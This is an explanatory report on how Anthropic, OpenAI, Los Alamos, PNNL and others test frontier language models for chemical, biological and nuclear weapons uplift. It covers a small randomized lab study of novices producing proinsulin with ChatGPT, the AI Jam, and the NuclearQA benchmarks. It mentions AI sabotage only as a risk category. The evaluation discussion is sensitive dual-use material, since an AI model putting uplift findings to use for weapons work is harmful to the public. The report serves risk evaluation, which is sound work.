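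Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. It does not cover nuclear weapons, but it deals only with the company's highest priorities, so the omission does not mean that nobody tests for nuclear risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a similar structure. It has a long section on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear evaluations, and its summary does not mention NNSA.

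The chemical and biological section reports experts' scores for the model's uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published comparable scores for nuclear weapons.

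### The Los Alamos study with OpenAI

On 10 July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a joint study to measure whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work, which earlier tests had not measured. In those tests, people answered questions in writing, and GPT-4 gave them a "mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). But a written answer does not show that a person can do the work. For example, it is easy to write that a sample needs mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by their mass, but much harder to carry it out correctly (OpenAI, 2024).

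Under the plan, people would perform harmless laboratory tasks as a stand-in for dangerous ones while using GPT-4o, a model that could take spoken questions and process camera images of equipment. OpenAI said that both experts and novices would take part, though the laboratory's announcement mentioned only experts. Possible tasks included putting foreign genetic material into an organism and growing and separating cells.

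A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that nonexperts had used AI to learn how to engineer bacteria to make insulin. It said the findings showed ways AI could raise novices' skills, but gave no numbers. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published the numbers in December 2025, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

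The finished study was smaller than planned. The participants were ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience; no experts took part. Five employees, chosen at random, could use the internet and consult ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, by typing, while the other five had only the internet. Each participant had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and prepare a sample for testing. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

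The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. That version also invented details of the equipment, and told people to press a nonexistent red button so often that the team named this the "red-button" problem. The o1 model seemed to avoid such mistakes, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

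| Result | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

(The paper's text says that one person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt. Its table of individual results shows two, which fits the total of three.)

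The group with ChatGPT did better on every measure, but chance could easily explain the difference. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same seven people would have finished in either group, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the ChatGPT group half the time. The gap was widest for the first attempt, where a result at least this favorable to ChatGPT would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results.

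The design also made it hard to detect a difference between the groups, because specialists helped participants in both groups who got stuck, and most people without AI eventually finished. The researchers recommend making future tasks harder, for example by limiting time or mislabeling samples, so that few people succeed without AI. They also suggest dividing a task into independent parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.

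They also argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer to record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. Such observations are useful. For instance, the trouble with equipment led them to suggest that a model could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory machines. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether the model helped.

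A larger trial has since made that comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes itself as the largest and longest randomized trial of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. AI gave them no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. It did help them grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

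Both studies tested models that are now well out of date. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a judgment the company describes as cautious.

Romero-Severson and colleagues anticipated that laboratory studies, which take weeks or months, would be too slow to repeat for every new model. They propose running one or a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps, and then building automated tests of those points.

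### What the two projects disclose

| | NNSA and Anthropic | Los Alamos and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Nuclear weapons | Biological threats |
| Models named | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT o1, after trials of a voice and video version |
| Test questions or task | Not public | Published |
| What the tests found | Not public | Published for each participant |
| Resulting safeguard | Classifier, with summary accuracy figures | None; suggestions only |
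| Laboratories named | None | Los Alamos |

Los Alamos could publish so much because its task, making proinsulin in bacteria, is ordinary biology, and a full description reveals little that could cause harm. NNSA was asking directly about weapons, so the public knows almost nothing about its nuclear evaluations, although it knows a fair amount about the classifier that came out of them.

Los Alamos paid for its study from its own research funds, while OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. OpenAI has said less about the results than Los Alamos has. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), posted three days after the date on the paper, describes the study's purpose but not its results.

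The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has also examined commercial chatbots. It published findings on their safeguards in November 2026, as reported by Dille (2026) in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

Anthropic thanked "DOE national laboratories" for helping to develop the nuclear classifier. When it announced a 2025 event for laboratory scientists, it also said that national laboratories had joined NNSA in evaluating its models from April 2024. It did not name the laboratories in either place. NNSA's own three laboratories are the most likely candidates because of their weapons expertise. PNNL's experts on nuclear materials could also have contributed, but nobody has said that they did.

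## PNNL's own published work with frontier models

Three PNNL projects come closest to the testing described so far: a one-day event in 2025 where scientists tried out companies' models, a report on AI in nuclear security, and a 2023 set of exam questions on nuclear science. All three were mainly about whether AI is useful rather than whether it could help someone cause harm.

### Tests of usefulness and tests of danger

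Scientists test a model's usefulness by picking tasks they would like help with and measuring how reliably it does them. When testing for danger, experts check whether the model helps with tasks that someone making a weapon would struggle with. Both tests need people who know the subject, because a wrong answer about chemistry can look as convincing as a right one.

Questions that test a model for weapons risk can be much like questions that test its usefulness to scientists. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon tested whether one of its own models could help with chemical and biological weapons. One test has 108 questions, each with a laboratory procedure that contains a single error for the model to fix. A biologist could use the same questions to find a good laboratory assistant. On another test, which covers troubleshooting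 in virology, Amazon's model scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%.

Scientists and people testing for danger interpret the results differently, though. A scientist counts a refusal as a failure, while someone testing for danger may use a version of the model that does not refuse. A model that gets a procedure right one time in ten is a poor assistant, but it might still help an attacker who has time for ten attempts and can tell which one worked.

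*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes Argonne National Laboratory's method for judging AI research assistants. The method combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, close study of a few research tasks, and observation of many scientists using a model on their own problems. Safety is an additional concern that applies to all four. At the time, Cappello and colleagues knew of no multiple-choice safety benchmark focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear science, and they were working on one for chemistry.

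PNNL's Claude-based cyber defense tool of January 2026 is a use of a model, not a test of its risk.

### The AI Jam of February 2025

On 28 February 2025, PNNL and eight other DOE laboratories held the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". Scientists spent the day giving research problems to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. More than 100 PNNL scientists took part, according to the lab's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025). PNNL put the total at more than 1,000 experts, OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* at about 1,500, and Plata and Yazak's Brookhaven article, *It's Time to Jam*, at more than 1,600.

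The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) names OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both new at the time. It is unclear whether PNNL scientists used Claude. Plata and Yazak write that Anthropic offered it to "several labs", and the caption of PNNL's video of the day mentions only OpenAI's models.

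People at PNNL asked the models about cybersecurity, power grids, difficult chemical conversions and how best to choose new techniques for sampling soil microbes. Wendy Shaw, who heads the laboratory's physical and computational sciences, studies how to copy the useful features of enzymes in industrial catalysts. Court Corley, director of PNNL's Center for AI, said the purpose was to assess how well the models "advance science and national security". He was referring to national security work that the laboratories could do with AI. PNNL did not report any attempts to get dangerous information from a model.

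#### How the scientists judged the answers

Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), participants did the judging themselves, with no common scoring scale. They worked alone or in groups of up to three. They recorded their prompts, the models' outputs and their own observations, and could remove anything sensitive they had entered by mistake. Berkeley Lab scheduled five and a half hours for work with the models and one hour for writing up the analysis.

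Scientists checked the model's answers against what they already knew. Russell Bent of Los Alamos asked for code to model natural gas pipelines and compared it with Bent's own earlier versions. Chuntian Cao of Brookhaven checked the model's figures for how atoms scatter X-rays against published databases. The figures agreed, but the model did not solve the harder, previously unsolved problem that Cao had brought.

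Paul Baity, also at Brookhaven, asked the model to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation, a task he chose because it was difficult but possible to check. The model quickly wrote the files that define the particle but got its spin wrong. It then couldn't work out which other files needed to change. Baity pointed it to them and spent most of the rest of the day fixing errors before the code worked. He concluded that for moderately complex tasks, prompting the model probably takes as long as doing the work without it.

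PNNL published no case in this much detail, and its article mostly conveys enthusiasm. Earlier AI tools had not impressed Bob Runkle, a manager in the National Security Directorate, but this time he jumped up to show a result to Nathan Hodas, one of PNNL's representatives on the TRAINS Taskforce. Hodas said the day had "won over a lot of AI skeptics". Nancy Washton, a chemist who helps guide AI literacy at the laboratory, estimated that AI lets a scientist do five times as much. Her estimate was not based on measurement, and Baity's experience is evidence against it.

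#### What the event could not measure

The AI Jam had no control group, so there is no way to tell how long the same scientists would have taken without AI. Participants applied to attend and chose their own problems, so neither they nor their problems were probably representative of laboratory staff and work in general. They also asked different questions, so counts of good answers would not be comparable across laboratories or models. Because the participants were experts, the event did not show how much a novice could do with the same help, which the Los Alamos study with OpenAI was designed to measure.

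The event was better suited to collecting examples. OpenAI counted more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts. A collection that large, with experts' comments attached, could show where models typically go wrong.

#### The promised report

In *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, published on the day of the event, OpenAI promised a follow-up report on the findings, and PNNL repeated the promise in March. The closest thing known to be public is OpenAI's undated recap, which lists the subjects scientists explored but gives no scores, comparisons or failures.

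The rules may help explain this. Laboratory leaders were to review the combined records for sensitive material, and then each company was to review the sessions with its models. The laboratories and the companies also had to review any publication based on the records. No publication could link results to a particular model unless all the companies agreed.

The companies may also use the approved records to train new models. That could make the models more useful to scientists, but it would make the problems in the records unreliable for testing those models later. The rules forbid sharing the records with anyone except participants, the DOE laboratories and the AI companies. On a plain reading, this excludes AISI, even though PNNL and most of the other host laboratories sat on its taskforce.

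Work of this kind can be published in detail. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), which came out of a separate event, includes a case study from each of 14 teams that used frontier models for nuclear energy research.

### A report on AI for nuclear security

Jessica Baweja, PNNL's other representative on the taskforce, led a report for NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, which works to prevent nuclear theft and sabotage around the world and wanted advice on what to do about AI. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (2025), which she wrote with Prashant Jain of Oak Ridge and Alan Evans of Sandia, collects the views of 15 experts from national laboratories. The report (PNNL-38324) is dated September 2025, though PNNL's website lists it under 30 May 2026.

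The experts filled in a questionnaire, some jointly with colleagues, and took part in two discussions in August 2025. Their expertise covered physical and computer security, transport, insider threats, nuclear engineering and AI. The acknowledgments list 16 people, nine of them from Oak Ridge and none from PNNL. The group was small, and Baweja and colleagues mostly attribute the answers to "several" or "many" experts, so the report can't show how common each opinion is among specialists.

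#### Uses and dangers at nuclear sites

Most of the experts prioritized physical security, where AI could help guards watch video, detect intruders and assess alarms. Computer security had similar support. Many also wanted better ways to detect insiders who might steal material or damage a plant. They noted that the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium had shown the limits of badge records and security cameras.

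The experts had mixed views on large language models. Some proposed using them to summarize incident reports and regulations, or to invent realistic attacks for training exercises, including ones that guards might not expect. Others suggested having a model search logs and emails for signs of an insider threat. One expert saw "no clear use case" for language models yet. Several worried about false statements where these could have serious consequences, and one warned against models trained by a hostile country or organization. The experts also noted that AI gives attackers another way in.

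Baweja and colleagues list a model's ability to write novel attack scenarios for guards as a benefit. The same model could presumably write them for attackers too, a possibility the researchers do not examine in any detail.

#### The proposed testbed

Only one expert thought the office should develop its own AI tools. The first of the report's six suggested activities is instead to create methods for testing AI products in particular security jobs. One expert had already done something similar, running simulated intrusions against several companies' video analysis systems. The hard part was comparing the systems' detection and false alarm rates.

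The experts did not want the office to certify products. One said the office still had to do some testing to teach others, but without producing "a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things".

Baweja and colleagues combine three of the six activities into a proposal for an integrated testbed, where staff would run standard tests on selected AI systems, for example in cameras, video analysis and access control. The tests would cover the systems' benefits and reliability, and the risk that an adversary might use them. Foreign partners could visit to learn the methods, companies designing advanced reactors could try out equipment, and regulators could evaluate AI systems that appear in license applications. The proposal gives no location, cost or schedule.

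Little of this concerns frontier models, and only one short section deals with language models and similar systems. Baweja and colleagues did not test any models or name any commercial ones. They discuss how to protect a nuclear site and do not consider whether a chatbot could help someone design a weapon. The testbed could include language models, since the list of equipment is open-ended, and one expert said that such models needed benchmarks for the office's missions. But the testbed would be a different facility from the one NSM-25 directed DOE to build for nuclear and radiological testing.

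### NuclearQA, an early benchmark

Two years earlier, PNNL had published *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests language models with 100 questions on nuclear physics, chemistry and materials. Specialists wrote the questions because those that software extracted from existing texts were not good enough. Three-quarters of the questions need only a few words in reply, such as how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom has, and the rest ask for an explanation. The specialists rated 31 questions easy, 33 medium and 36 hard.

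The team also rejected automatic scoring. A program that counts matching letters would give half credit for "H", the symbol for hydrogen, when the correct answer is "He", for helium. Allowing a margin of error for numbers doesn't work either, because it could accept 7.99 as oxygen's atomic number, which is 8, even though atomic numbers must be whole numbers. An expert therefore graded every answer from 5 (correct) to 1 (nonsense or off topic).

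| Model | Size (weights) | Correct answers out of 100 | Wrong but related | Nonsense | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 27 | 21 | 32 | 2.90 |
| Galactica | 1.3 billion | 16 | 29 | 19 | 2.84 |
| Flan T5 | 770 million | 13 | 50 | 6 | 3.09 |
| UnifiedQA | 770 million | 5 | 11 | 32 | 2.02 |

Flan T5 had the highest average despite only 13 correct answers, because half its replies were wrong but on the right topic. Acharya and colleagues ranked the models by correct answers instead, which put Llama 2 first. Some of Llama 2's failures were invented conversations about the question between people with the usernames of real Twitter users.

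These results are now out of date. All four models were small even for 2023, and they did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Only one expert did the grading, so it is unknown whether another would have agreed. The questions have also been online since 2023, so later models may have been trained on them.

NNSA's nonproliferation research office helped pay for NuclearQA, but the benchmark does not measure proliferation risk. Its sample questions cover ordinary science, not the weapons knowledge that NNSA drew on for the nuclear classifier it developed with Anthropic.

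### What has replaced it

Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos developed the successor, *NuclearQAv2*, because they wanted a larger benchmark that needed less of experts' time. They used a standard nuclear engineering textbook to produce 1,239 questions: 750 with yes-or-no answers, 206 with numbers and 283 with short phrases. Some questions came from experts and the textbook's own exercises. A language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the others, and people removed the unclear ones.

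Scoring is automatic. Numerical answers count as correct if they are within 15% of the expected value, and a second language model grades the phrases. Of nine models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B did best with 79.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 78.9%. That gap is too small to show which of the two is better. Mistral 7B did worst with 35.5%.

These percentages are not comparable with Llama 2's 27 correct answers in 2023. A model that guessed on every yes-or-no question and failed all the others would score about 30%. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. One sample question asks how much natural uranium an enrichment plant needs to make fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the answer key gives 200 kg. The true figure depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, which the question omits. The 15% margin covers many reasonable assumptions,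 but not all.

Like NuclearQA, the new benchmark tests textbook knowledge, not uplift. None of the nine models is among today's strongest.

It is unclear whether PNNL has since scored newer models in chemistry, biology or nonproliferation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, covers nonproliferation as a matter of policy. It contains 151 scenarios in which a model advises a state, of which 76 concern nuclear escalation and 25 each concern nonproliferation, proliferation and arms control. Models differed in what they recommended, and how often they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use depended on which state they were advising. The benchmark measures a model's inclinations, which matter to governments that use AI to prepare decisions, but not its technical knowledge of weapons.
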